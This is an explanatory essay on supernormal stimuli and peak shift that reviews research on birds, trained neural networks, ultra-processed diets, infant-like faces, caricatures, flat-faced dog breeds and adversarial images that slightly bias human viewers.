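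Female green tree frogs may illustrate the harmless case. They prefer the males that call loudest and most often. As long as every loud call in the pond comes from a male of her own species, a female loses little by having no upper limit to this preference. Males can call only so loudly and so often, but a loudspeaker can exceed both limits.

The argument explains why a false peak can survive, but not why it arises. A bird that ignored every egg above normal size would have done just as well in a world without giant eggs. To explain the preference for the giant egg, we also need something that makes the response increase with egg size, such as a tendency for stronger stimulation to draw stronger responses, or a real advantage in favouring the larger of two eggs within the natural range.

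### Preferences that appear in trained networks

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used small neural networks to show that training alone could produce a stronger response to stimuli outside the training range. Each network had an artificial retina of 36 cells, ten intermediate units and one output representing the acceptance or rejection of a mate. They trained the networks to accept a crude bird with a tail two squares long and reject one with a tail one square long. The trained networks responded even more strongly to birds with longer tails. Nobody had selected for that preference, so Enquist and Arak proposed that such hidden biases drive the evolution of ornaments like the peacock's tail.

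Other researchers could not reproduce the result. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, reports trying with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa, using the same network design and the same birds. They showed each of 20 networks 150 images per generation: 50 of the right species, 50 of the wrong one and 50 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting the right species and lost one for accepting anything else. The ten best networks left two copies each, with small random changes. After 10,000 generations, the networks accepted the two-square tail 98.1% of the time and the one-square tail 2.6% of the time. They often accepted a three-square tail too, but reliably less often than the two-square tail they were trained on. Tails of fractional length, which might have revealed a slight shift, were not accepted more often than the training tail either.

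Kamo suspects that Enquist and Arak had not fully trained their networks, but their paper describes the training too briefly for anyone to be sure. If Kamo is right, the networks' preference for long tails resulted from incomplete training.

However, Kamo's tests covered only a handful of bird-like images. A retina of 36 squares, each filled or empty, allows nearly 69 billion images, and the maximum test concerns all of them. In the main experiment, the networks had to reject the same 20 random patterns in every generation. When Kamo instead drew new random patterns each generation, the networks accepted the right bird every time but also continued to accept about 60% of the random patterns. So networks that succeed with 20 fixed patterns may have learned to reject those and little else, and a search of all the images might have found other random patterns that they accept. The absence of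 a preference for longer tails therefore doesn't show that the best-scoring image was a bird.

The choice of examples also affects which exaggerations a network accepts. When the random patterns had only two filled squares, Kamo's networks accepted a bird with extra-long wings nearly as often as the right bird, probably because more filled squares had become a sign of the right answer.

*Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (Bullock and Cliff, 1996) examines a related 1994 model by Enquist and Arak, in which a coloured pattern and a network evolved together. The network had to recognize the pattern in nine positions and four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and the patterns became symmetrical and brightly coloured. Bullock and Cliff reproduced this result, then used sixteen orientations, since real objects don't appear only at quarter turns. The patterns lost their structure and tended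 towards a single bold colour, even when they started out perfectly symmetrical. The networks were biased towards uniformity in both versions, and the symmetry had been a by-product of using only quarter turns. Bullock and Cliff also suspect that the bright colours came partly from the way the program made its random changes.

This result undermines the model as an explanation of butterfly wings, but it is relevant to where the strongest response lies. A search for the patterns a network could recognize most reliably produced something close to a coloured square. But the search began from random patterns, and the network could change along with them, so the result doesn't show that the square drew a stronger response than a natural object the network was meant to detect.

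Other biologists have criticized these models as too simple to represent an animal's brain. But Ghirlanda and Enquist's *How training and testing histories affect generalization* shows that a simple network reproduces how peak shift changes when an animal is trained with almost no errors or tested without rewards. Such networks therefore support the claim that discrimination training can displace a peak, but only weakly support the claim that it must.

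### How a costly mistake removes a false peak

If a false peak survives because nothing penalizes it, a penalty should remove it. Suppose the animal in the worked example starts to meet a harmful object at +1, which creates a second holding-back curve the same size as the one at −1. The two curves pull equally in opposite directions, so the peak returns to exactly 0. The animal now prefers the right thing, but its response there falls from 0.70 to 0.39.

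Brood parasites, birds that leave their eggs for others to raise, provide a natural version of this experiment. Hosts that raise a young cuckoo usually lose their whole brood. Many hosts of the common cuckoo now throw out eggs that look different from their own, or abandon the nest, while species that cuckoos rarely use tend to accept odd eggs more readily. This defence is partly learned, since some hosts learn to recognise their own eggs from the first clutch they lay. Birds that reject odd eggs also sometimes throw out one of their own by mistake.

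Cuckoos are an imperfect comparison with supernormal stimuli, because their eggs usually succeed by resembling the host's eggs, not by exaggerating their features. The chick's begging is closer to a supernormal stimulus, yet many hosts that reject foreign eggs will feed a cuckoo chick much larger than themselves. Learning may partly explain why they accept the chick. A bird that learned what its young look like from a first brood containing only a cuckoo would reject its own chicks in later years, which could be worse for it than being fooled again. Chick rejection is possible, though, since some Australian hosts abandon cuckoo chicks or throw them out of the nest.

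Hosts also correct their response only to the kinds of egg that have harmed them, so they don't become generally resistant to being fooled. Cuckoos then gain by laying eggs that the hosts still accept, often because the eggs are closer mimics. Researchers who train image classifiers on adversarial examples rely on the same principle. Animals can make this correction only if they encounter the bad case, suffer harm from it, and survive in large enough numbers to learn or breed. Male jewel beetles have been harmed by trying to mate with bottles, but bottles are recent, and a male gets no clear signal that he has made a mistake.

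### When the exaggeration stays recognizable

Peak shift by itself predicts a mild exaggeration as long as everything else about the object stays the same, as it did in Hanson's apparatus, where only the colour of the light changed. A search that could change anything would still settle on a wavelength near 550 nanometres, but it could give any value to features that don't affect the pigeon's response. This is how a rotating striped cylinder can excite a male butterfly more than a female does. The object can become unrecognizable even if no single feature is extreme.

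If the response sums scores for many features, and each score has a small peak shift, the highest-scoring object is slightly exaggerated in every feature, like a caricature. Lee and colleagues mention that people recognize caricatures of faces better than real faces, and that peak shift is one proposed explanation. Shifts of 0.29 units in each of a hundred independent features put the object about 2.9 units from the natural one, although no single feature looks odd.

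An open-ended response leads to a recognizable object only if the preferred feature soon reaches a physical limit. Male graylings prefer darker females, but no female can be darker than black, and a black butterfly is still plainly a butterfly. Size has no comparable limit. A bird that always preferred the larger egg would favour one too large to sit on, unless some other feature, such as the egg's curvature or feel, weakened the response.

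Staddon's argument implies that the favourite will lie where a wrong response never harmed the animal's ancestors, though it doesn't predict how extreme the favourite will be. If those ancestors met bad cases on every side of the good ones, there is little room for a false peak nearby. This is plausible for one feature, such as egg size, where meeting some eggs that were too small and some that were too large would be enough. With many features it is much less likely, because the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of cases any animal can meet. Even Kamo's 36 black and white squares allowed billions of combinations, and 20 examples of nonsense covered almost none of them.

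## Human appetites for processed food, infant-like faces and cartoons

Barrett argues that people make supernormal stimuli for themselves, such as sugary drinks, French fries and stuffed animals with huge eyes. In her account, instincts drew our ancestors' attention to rare and necessary things, and still work the same way now that those things are cheap. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements.

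Researchers could measure gull chicks' responses by counting pecks. The choice of which response to measure matters more with people, because a person can eat a lot of something without liking it much, or buy a dog while knowing that its breed has trouble breathing.

### Eating more without liking it more

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 20 adults lived in a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets and mass-produced bread, are industrial formulations of cheap ingredients and additives. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed, matched the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and told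 people to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, an increase of roughly a fifth. The extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed the same. People gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

If ultra-processed meals worked like the giant egg, we would expect people to find them more attractive. But the pleasantness ratings for the two diets differed by only about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance, and ratings of hunger and fullness didn't differ reliably either. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people rated pleasantness on only four days, after the first bite of a meal, and a sample of 20 could easily miss a modest difference. Also, the bird that neglected its own egg had both eggs in front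 of it, but Hall's subjects never chose between the diets and ate whatever that fortnight's menu offered.

The size of the effect also depended on the meals. One day a week, each person stayed in a chamber that measured their energy use, and ate meals served only on those days. On chamber days they ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 and 2,627 kcal. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, although the gap between the diets was still 459 kcal a day in the second week.

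A longer trial, UPDATE, tested food that people ate at home. For *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) recruited 55 staff of a London hospital who were overweight or obese and got at least half their energy from ultra-processed food. They were to spend eight weeks on each diet, with a four-week break between. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost weight on both, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The ultra-processed diet was probably healthier than what they had been eating. So ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight, and the overeating in Hall's ward must have had a more specific cause.

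Participants in this trial preferred the ultra-processed food in some respects. They rated its flavours higher, and ten dropped out during the minimally processed diet, while none dropped out during the ultra-processed one. Dropping out was the closest anyone in these trials came to choosing between the diets. But participants also rated the minimally processed diet lower for delivery and preparation, and that alone might have led some to quit.

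People do not overeat ultra-processed food in every trial. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial by Preston and colleagues in which 43 young men spent three weeks eating mostly ultra-processed food and three weeks eating almost none. Their energy intake did not differ significantly between the two diets. But the men lived at home, and the researchers had no objective way to check what they ate.

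### Energy density, texture and speed

Hall's two diets were less closely matched than they seem. The ultra-processed meals contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, which lowered that diet's average energy density. Without drinks, the ultra-processed food had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed food 1.06. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by 17 kcal a minute. Soft food needs less chewing, so a person can swallow a lot of it before feeling full.

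*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* argues that these two differences, in energy density and eating speed, explain the overeating better than "hyperpalatability", an unnaturally strong appeal to the senses. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) later tested eating speed on its own in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 people two diets for two weeks each. Both diets were about 95% ultra-processed and were matched for liking, portion size and energy density, but one used foods whose texture makes people eat slowly. People ate 369 kcal a day less on that diet. It also contained less fat (22% of its energy against 33%), but the researchers found that this did not explain the lower intake.

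The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overeat ultra-processed food because its taste overwhelms them. People liked the two diets equally, and a change in texture greatly reduced how much they ate.

Another trial separates energy density from palatability. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) describes four diets that people eat for a week each. "Hyperpalatable" here means high in both fat and sugar, both fat and salt, or both carbohydrate and salt. Hall explained the results from the first 18 of a planned 36 people in an interview with Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action*. The percentages in the table are shares of the meals' energy.

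| Diet | Ultra-processed | Hyperpalatable | kcal per gram, without drinks | Overeating compared with the first diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, dense, more hyperpalatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | About 1,000 kcal a day |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyperpalatable | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | Yes, perhaps less |
| Ultra-processed, not dense, less hyperpalatable | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | No |

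In the last row, a diet full of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers did not make people overeat once its energy density was as low as that of home-cooked food. Hall's interim figures show no significant differences in pleasantness or eating speed, so in this trial energy density seems to matter even when speed is about the same. These results cover only half the sample, though, and the effect of hyperpalatable foods is still uncertain. The technical definition of "hyperpalatable" also covers a lot of ordinary cooking, since even the minimally processed diet got over half its energy from foods that meet it.

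People offset most of the extra calories in energy-dense food by eating less of it, and they overeat because this adjustment is incomplete. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the meals in Hall's 2019 trial, excluding drinks and snacks. If people had eaten the same weight of food on both diets, the denser ultra-processed meals would have given them about 81% more energy. The meals gave them only 15% more, because people ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, and all 20 participants ate more by weight on that diet. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, another reanalysis of the same meals, also reports that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

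Brunstrom and colleagues think the more interesting question is why people consumed so few calories on the unprocessed diet. By weight, about half of what they ate was food with less than 1 kcal per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, and accepted fewer calories in exchange. This is speculative, but the researchers have a point that the unprocessed diet may have been the unusual one for these subjects. Most blood measurements after the ultra-processed diet were close to those on arrival, so the subjects had probably been eating something similar at home.

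### Fat together with carbohydrate

There is better evidence of a special attraction in foods that combine fat with carbohydrate. According to Brunstrom and colleagues, several studies have found that people get more reward from a food with a fairly even blend of the two, such as a croissant, than from one with the same calories mainly as fat, such as cheese, or mainly as carbohydrate, such as pretzels. They measure the blend with an index,

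B = 1 − |2x − 1|

where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together. An even split gives 1. If 90% comes from carbohydrate, or 90% from fat, the index is 0.2.

In Hall's trial, the separate items people ate at lunch averaged 0.65 on the ultra-processed diet and 0.43 on the unprocessed one. Whole lunches were much closer, at 0.82 and 0.74. People on the unprocessed diet had evidently combined fatty items with starchy ones. They also tended to eat more calories in meals with a more even blend.

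This preference peaks in the middle of its range, unlike a bird's preference for ever larger eggs. Something like a cheese sandwich would already have the best blend. A manufacturer can supply that blend in every bite, so that people don't have to assemble it themselves, but cannot make it more balanced than an even split.

Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found that combining fat and carbohydrate made food more rewarding to people of healthy weight but not to people with overweight or obesity, even though this attraction is supposed to explain obesity. Perhaps years of eating such food dull the response, but if not, the combination explains less about obesity than it seems to.

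### Whether "supernormal" explains anything about food

If the response is calories eaten and the natural object is an unprocessed meal, Hall's ultra-processed diet was a supernormal stimulus by definition. But calling it one doesn't tell us which feature people respond to. The trials identified it by changing a particular feature, such as texture.

The energy density and softness of ultra-processed food are also not clearly outside the natural range. Nuts have around 6 kcal per gram, about three times as much as Hall's ultra-processed food, and a ripe banana is as soft as most cakes. But eating dense, soft food at every meal may be new. Moreover, a supernormal stimulus is supposed to attract more strongly than the natural one, as when a bird abandons its egg for a bigger one. Eating fast seems to make people overeat because the signal to stop comes late, not because the food attracts them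 more.

The comparison with animals suggests why people lack a better defence against overeating. Staddon's argument implies that there was little selection against overeating soft, dense food if our ancestors rarely had the chance to do it for weeks on end. None of the feeding trials tested this, and the people in them did have some defence, since they ate a smaller weight of food when it was dense.

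A doughnut also differs from a plaster egg, which can't hatch, in being a real example of its category. It supplies energy, and for a hungry walker far from home it is very good food. It is a degenerate maximum only if the category is something like "what to live on".

### Infant features and the wish to care

In 1943 Lorenz proposed that certain features of infants, which he called the *Kindchenschema* or baby schema, trigger caring behaviour in adults. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* lists these features as a head that is large for the body, a big cranium, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, round cheeks and a soft surface. *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’* notes that he arrived at the schema by looking at examples, without measuring anything.

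In 1977 Sternglanz and colleagues varied the size and position of the features in pictures of infant faces, and found that people preferred a large forehead, a small chin and large eyes. In 2009 Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies, changing the width of the face, the length of the forehead and the sizes of the eyes, nose and mouth. People rated the babies with stronger infant features as cuter and said they wanted to take care of them more.

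So the response doesn't peak at the average baby. But this falls well short of the maximum test, because an altered photograph of a baby still shows a baby, and some real babies have bigger eyes than others. Saying that one wants to look after a baby in a photograph also takes little effort, and nobody in the study had to look after one.

The response extends beyond babies. *That brachycephalic look* describes early studies in which people found line drawings of children, animals and cartoon versions of inanimate objects cuter when the drawings had the proportions of a young face. Young children respond this way too. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, altered pictures of people, dogs and cats and showed them to children aged three to six. The infant features affected both how cute the children said a face was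 and where they looked.

People may use the same process to judge how babyish human and animal faces are. Looking at babyish faces for a while changes how people judge the next face, and *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* reports that this after-effect carries over from one species to another. A shared process would explain why a puppy can set off a response that presumably evolved for infants.

But these experiments compare one version of a face with another version of the same face. They show that a cartoon can trigger the response, much as a bottle can trigger mating attempts in a jewel beetle. To show that the cartoon is supernormal, researchers would need to find that it triggers a stronger response than a real baby does, preferably by measuring what people do rather than what they say.

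### When an exaggerated face is easier to recognize

Caricatures provide a cleaner comparison because the exaggerated picture is tested directly against an accurate one. The task also differs, since the viewer has to identify the person rather than judge how appealing they are.

A computer can make a caricature by comparing a face with the average face and enlarging the differences:

caricature = average + k × (face − average)

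Setting k = 1 gives the original face. If someone's nose is 55 mm long and the average is 50 mm, k = 1.5 makes it 57.5 mm. A value below 1 moves the face towards the average and produces an "anti-caricature".

*fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* summarizes studies in which caricatures improved recognition, in both photographs and line drawings, while anti-caricatures made people slower and less accurate. People who learned a new face from a caricature later recognized the real face better. Caricatures also helped artificial neural networks recognize faces. Peak shift would predict an effect in this direction if each face is a rewarded stimulus and the average face an unrewarded one.

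*Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* found no such advantage for faces that people already knew. Participants looked at each picture for a fairly long time, and an earlier paper by Lee and Perrett had argued that caricatures help with familiar faces only when "processing is compromised in some way", for example by a very brief glimpse. Exaggerating the shape of unfamiliar faces did help. The task was to decide whether a face was familiar, so the exaggeration presumably helped people realize sooner that they didn't know the face.

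Caricatures can also help when poor eyesight impairs face processing. *Improving face identity perception in age-related macular degeneration via caricaturing* tested people with a disease that damages central vision. Caricatures helped them tell faces apart in every eye with mild vision loss, by as much as they helped young adults with normal sight. With moderate or severe loss, they helped in about half of cases. The test used ratings, so it didn't measure how many more friends a patient would recognize in the street.

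Line drawings may be a special case. *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* cites work in which exaggeration improved recognition of drawings but not of photographs, which conflicts with the summary above. It adds that people recognize simple line drawings poorly, taking about four seconds even for caricatures. This fits Lee and Perrett's explanation that when a picture contains little information, exaggerating the person's distinctive features makes up for some of what is missing, which isn't necessary in a good photograph of a friend.

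The same study also tested whether exaggeration makes a familiar face more attractive, as the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein had suggested in a theory of art. It didn't in photographs. A caricature can therefore be the best picture for recognizing someone without being the most attractive. It is also a mild exaggeration compared with the butterfly's striped cylinder, because the formula enlarges only the ways the person differs from the average and leaves two eyes above a nose. With a large enough k, even that arrangement breaks down. The title of the study of hyper-caricatured faces indicates that extreme caricatures activate a part of the visual brain that responds to objects.

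### Flat-faced dogs

Liking a photograph of a baby does nothing to the baby. With dogs, people have had many generations in which to breed the animal towards what they like. The pug, the French bulldog and the English bulldog have short, rounded heads and large eyes, which make their faces resemble those of infants. The taste is old. *Owner Awareness, Motivation and Ethical Considerations in the Choice of Brachycephalic Breeds* mentions a flat-faced dog's skull from a cemetery in Turkey, about 2,000 years old. ("Brachycephalic" means short-headed.)

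The shape harms the dogs because a short skull leaves less room for the tongue and soft palate, which can then block the airway. The resulting disease, brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, affects about half the dogs in these three breeds, according to *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*. Liu, Troconis and colleagues (2017), in *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)*, describe signs that range from snoring to life-threatening collapse.

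These breeds have other health problems besides breathing difficulties. Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, surveyed 2,168 owners of these breeds. The disorders owners reported most often included allergies, skin-fold infections, eye ulcers and the airway syndrome, even though half the dogs were about two and a half years old or younger. Tomlinson, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *BOAS in the Boston Terrier*, note that within these breeds, dogs with more extreme shapes have a higher risk of airway, eye, nerve and dental disease.

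In a survey of 320 dog owners, *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* found that 95.3% liked the flat face, 84.4% loved the large, round eyes and 64.7% valued an appearance that made them feel protective. These owners care about dogs, and their affection helps to create demand for animals that struggle to breathe.

Looks are only part of the explanation. When asked why they had acquired the breed, 94.1% of the Italian owners cited behaviour and 74.4% cited appearance, although appearance came first in an earlier British study. *Health of Pug dogs in the UK* reports that the odds of a pug having a recorded problem with aggression were about a third of those for other dogs, and that flat-faced dogs are more affectionate and cooperative with strangers in tests of behaviour. Fashion must matter too, because the French bulldog already had a flat face in 2013, when it ranked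 fourteenth among newly registered breeds in the UK, and it had risen to third by 2024.

Some people who care about these breeds are also trying to undo the damage. Liu and colleagues measured 604 dogs to find which proportions go with the disease, so that breeders could select against them. Vets can now grade how well a dog breathes, and *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the grading to 898 dogs of 14 further breeds. This grading makes a correction possible because it measures the harm separately from the appearance. But it came after the breeds had become popular, and the Danish paper cites research in which owners of flat-faced dogs cared less about health when choosing a breed than other owners did.

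Breeding differs from an unrestricted search because every step has to produce a living dog. A stuffed toy can have far larger eyes than any pug and costs less to buy and keep, yet people who own such toys still want dogs. They evidently want more from a pet than infant features, and this has kept the bred animals recognizable as dogs, though not healthy.

### Wanting and believing

Barrett describes mother birds that preferred to feed a fake beak on a stick if it was wider and redder than a real chick's. People who coo over a big-eyed cartoon don't try to feed it. They may buy the toy and watch the film, but they know it isn't a child, and if the cartoon and a real toddler were both in danger, nobody would hesitate over which to save. The drawing triggers the feeling of cuteness without changing people's belief about what it is, or most of the behaviour that depends on that belief.

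The food trials show a different kind of gap, between what people know and what they do. Hall's subjects knew the study was about how processed and unprocessed diets affect the amount people eat. They still ate about 500 kcal a day more on the processed diet, though they didn't report enjoying it more or feeling less full. Eating more didn't require any false belief about the food, and most people who eat too many sweets would agree that sweets are not a good diet. How far such knowledge can change what people do is a separate question.

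The dog owners knew the relevant facts too, at least in general. In the Italian survey, 77.5% had heard of the breathing disorder before they got their dog, yet 81% rated their own dog's health as good or excellent. If half of these dogs had the disorder, the Danish paper's figure, then at least three in ten owners called an affected dog healthy. The Italian dogs may have been healthier than average, but *Health of Pug dogs in the UK* also reports that owners of flat-faced breeds judge their dogs' health differently from vets. An owner can accept that the breed has trouble breathing and still find her own dog's snoring charming.

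Infant features may also affect beliefs directly. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* found that babyish names, faces and AI avatars influenced what people expected of a decision-maker's morals. A round face can influence this judgement because people usually have very little evidence about a stranger's character, whereas they have plenty of evidence that a cartoon is not a child.

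## Slightly altered images that bias human viewers

A person who sees a photograph for a fraction of a second has little evidence about what it shows, so a weak cue is more likely to sway their answer. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this when they tested whether pictures altered to fool computers would also mislead people. A gradient search requires calculating how each pixel affects the final answer, which they couldn't do for a human brain, so they ran the search on artificial networks and hoped that the altered pictures would affect people too.

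There was some reason to expect that pictures altered to fool neural networks would also affect people. A picture that fools one network often fools others with a different design or different training photographs, and a picture that fools five networks is extremely likely to fool a sixth. When Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of a cat so that more networks at once would classify it as a dog, it also looked more like a dog to people.

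### Attacking ten networks at once

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and fell into three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, Elsayed and colleagues looked for a pattern of small changes that would make ten networks classify it as the other category in its pair.

They placed a layer in front of each network to imitate the human eye, which sees fine detail only near the point it is looking at. The layer blurs a picture more towards its edges, by an amount they calculated from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance to the screen. This kept the search from relying on details that no viewer could see.

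The search maximized a combined score, essentially the geometric mean of the probabilities that the ten networks gave to the wrong answer:

combined score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)^(1/10)

Suppose nine networks give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.81, but the geometric mean is only 0.57. A single low probability reduces the score a lot, so the search has to raise all ten.

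At each step, the search moved every pixel by 2 brightness levels in the direction that raised the score. It then pulled back any pixel that was more than 32 levels from its original value. Elsayed and colleagues kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks. In slides from September 2018, they also report results for two networks that they had left out of the attack. These classified at least 96% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 6% to 17% of the altered ones.

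### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial, a participant looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten random high-contrast patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The participant had a little over two seconds to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog", by pressing a button.

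The exposure was short partly because people with plenty of time get almost every picture right, which would hide a slight bias towards the wrong answer. After a brief glimpse, they make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a slight bias can show up as more mistakes.

The other reason is that a short glimpse limits the time available for feedback in the brain. The networks used in the attack pass information in one direction, from pixels to answer, but the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones. Researchers generally believe that limiting feedback makes the brain's processing more like that of a one-way network. The experiment therefore tested human vision in the conditions where an effect was most likely. This was a sensible way to find out whether there is any effect at all, but it doesn't show how easily the same pictures would mislead someone who had time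 to look.

### Why the experiment needed two controls

People may make more mistakes on altered pictures simply because the changes make the pictures harder to see. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each picture's pattern top to bottom and added it to the same picture. The flipped pattern is just as strong and has the same texture, but it no longer lines up with features of the picture such as a cat's outline or fur. It changed the answers of the two outside networks on at most about 1.5% of pictures. If the original pattern causes more human errors than the flipped one, its alignment with the picture must matter.

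But this doesn't establish that the pattern makes a cat look like a dog. A pattern that happened to cover the cat's ears would also cause errors, because a person who can't make out the cat has to guess, and the only wrong answer is "dog". The flipped pattern would leave the ears visible.

The "false" condition deals with this problem by offering two wrong answers. A person with buttons for "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards one of the two animals, this time by up to 40 levels. If the pattern only covered up parts of the aeroplane, people would have no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat" and would pick the targeted animal half the time.

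The false condition wouldn't have been enough by itself either, because it never offers the right answer. A bias there might only sway a guess between two wrong options. The comparison with the flipped pattern shows whether the changes can draw people away from a correct answer when one is available.

### How large the effect was

In the false condition, people chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It was clear in quick answers but not in slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues take this as a sign that people felt more confident when the pattern worked.

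When the right answer was available, most people did worse on the altered pictures:

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, and it adds up to 61 cases out of 91. In the other 30, a person did no worse with the original pattern than with the flipped one.

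Several of the same researchers later returned to these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They estimate that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original pattern than with the flipped one. For the two outside networks, the difference was 72 to 89 points. So the changes affected people, but perhaps a tenth as much as they affected the networks.

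Veerabadran and colleagues also warn that changes of 32 levels are large enough to hide the parts of a picture that people need. They repeated the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. Participants still misclassified 13.5% of pictures with the original pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hiding parts of the picture may explain some of the earlier effect. It can't explain the bias in the false condition, though, because there was no correct answer for the changes to hide.

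### Choosing between two versions of one picture

To avoid large changes and brief glimpses, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The obvious content is the same in both versions, so it can't decide the answer, but a very faint difference between them might. No pixel changed by more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, depending on the trial.

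They ran three such experiments, each with different pairs. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of people's choices that matched the networks' predictions exceeded 50%.

| The two versions, for the question "Which looks more like a cat?" | People | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 |
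| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with the pattern flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 |

Each experiment addresses a weakness in the others. With the two cats, the networks' changes might have sharpened one and blurred the other. Flipping the pattern left to right makes this explanation less likely, because the flipped pattern has the same strength and texture as the original. The original did distort the picture more noticeably, but a further check showed that people weren't choosing the picture that looked more distorted.

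The cat-or-truck experiment is the most convincing. People saw the same pairs of pictures and were asked either which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, which wouldn't happen if they were just picking the sharper, cleaner or odder picture. But the question is strange, and a person asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may not be sure what the researchers want.

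The bias appeared in every category and grew with the size of the changes. Even changes of 2 levels had a reliable effect. At that size, people in the cat-or-truck experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. People would score 52% if they followed the networks on 4 of every 100 trials and guessed at random on the other 96. The outside network's score corresponds to following them on about 71 of every 100 trials.

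Inattention probably lowered the human figure a little, since anyone who clicks without looking scores 50%, but it can't account for most of the gap. Each person answered 104 questions, 8 of which had an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who got one of those 8 wrong (or two, in the cat-or-truck experiment).

The networks were also poor at predicting which pictures would sway people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared how strongly each picture biased people with how strongly it biased an outside network. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the pictures identically.

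Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the layer imitating the eye was important for affecting people, and a cat they altered without it looked less like a dog. But in the team's later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues couldn't detect a reliable benefit from it. So a search may not need to model the human eye to find changes that influence human viewers.

### Edges and shape

Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the patterns in their altered pictures often broke up or strengthened the edges of objects, or changed the texture. Some altered dark areas, where a small change in brightness is easier to see. These were informal impressions, but Veerabadran and colleagues later examined the role of edges more carefully by comparing two kinds of network.

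A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a picture and builds its answer from local patches. A self-attention network also divides the picture into patches, but each patch can influence how the network processes every other, however far apart they are. The self-attention networks in this study relied somewhat more on shape, scoring 46.9% on a measure of shape bias, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks.

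Veerabadran and colleagues used each kind of network to push the same photograph towards the same wrong category, changing pixel values by up to 16 levels, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that category. People chose the version from the self-attention networks 60% to 63% of the time. The changes in those versions contained more edges and tended to follow the contours of objects. Across pairs, people also tended to choose the version with stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges explain a small part of their choices.

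The advantage of self-attention networks over convolutional ones was less clear when people never saw the two kinds of altered picture together. In a version of the cat-or-truck experiment, the bias was 2.5 points with self-attention networks and 1.5 with convolutional ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

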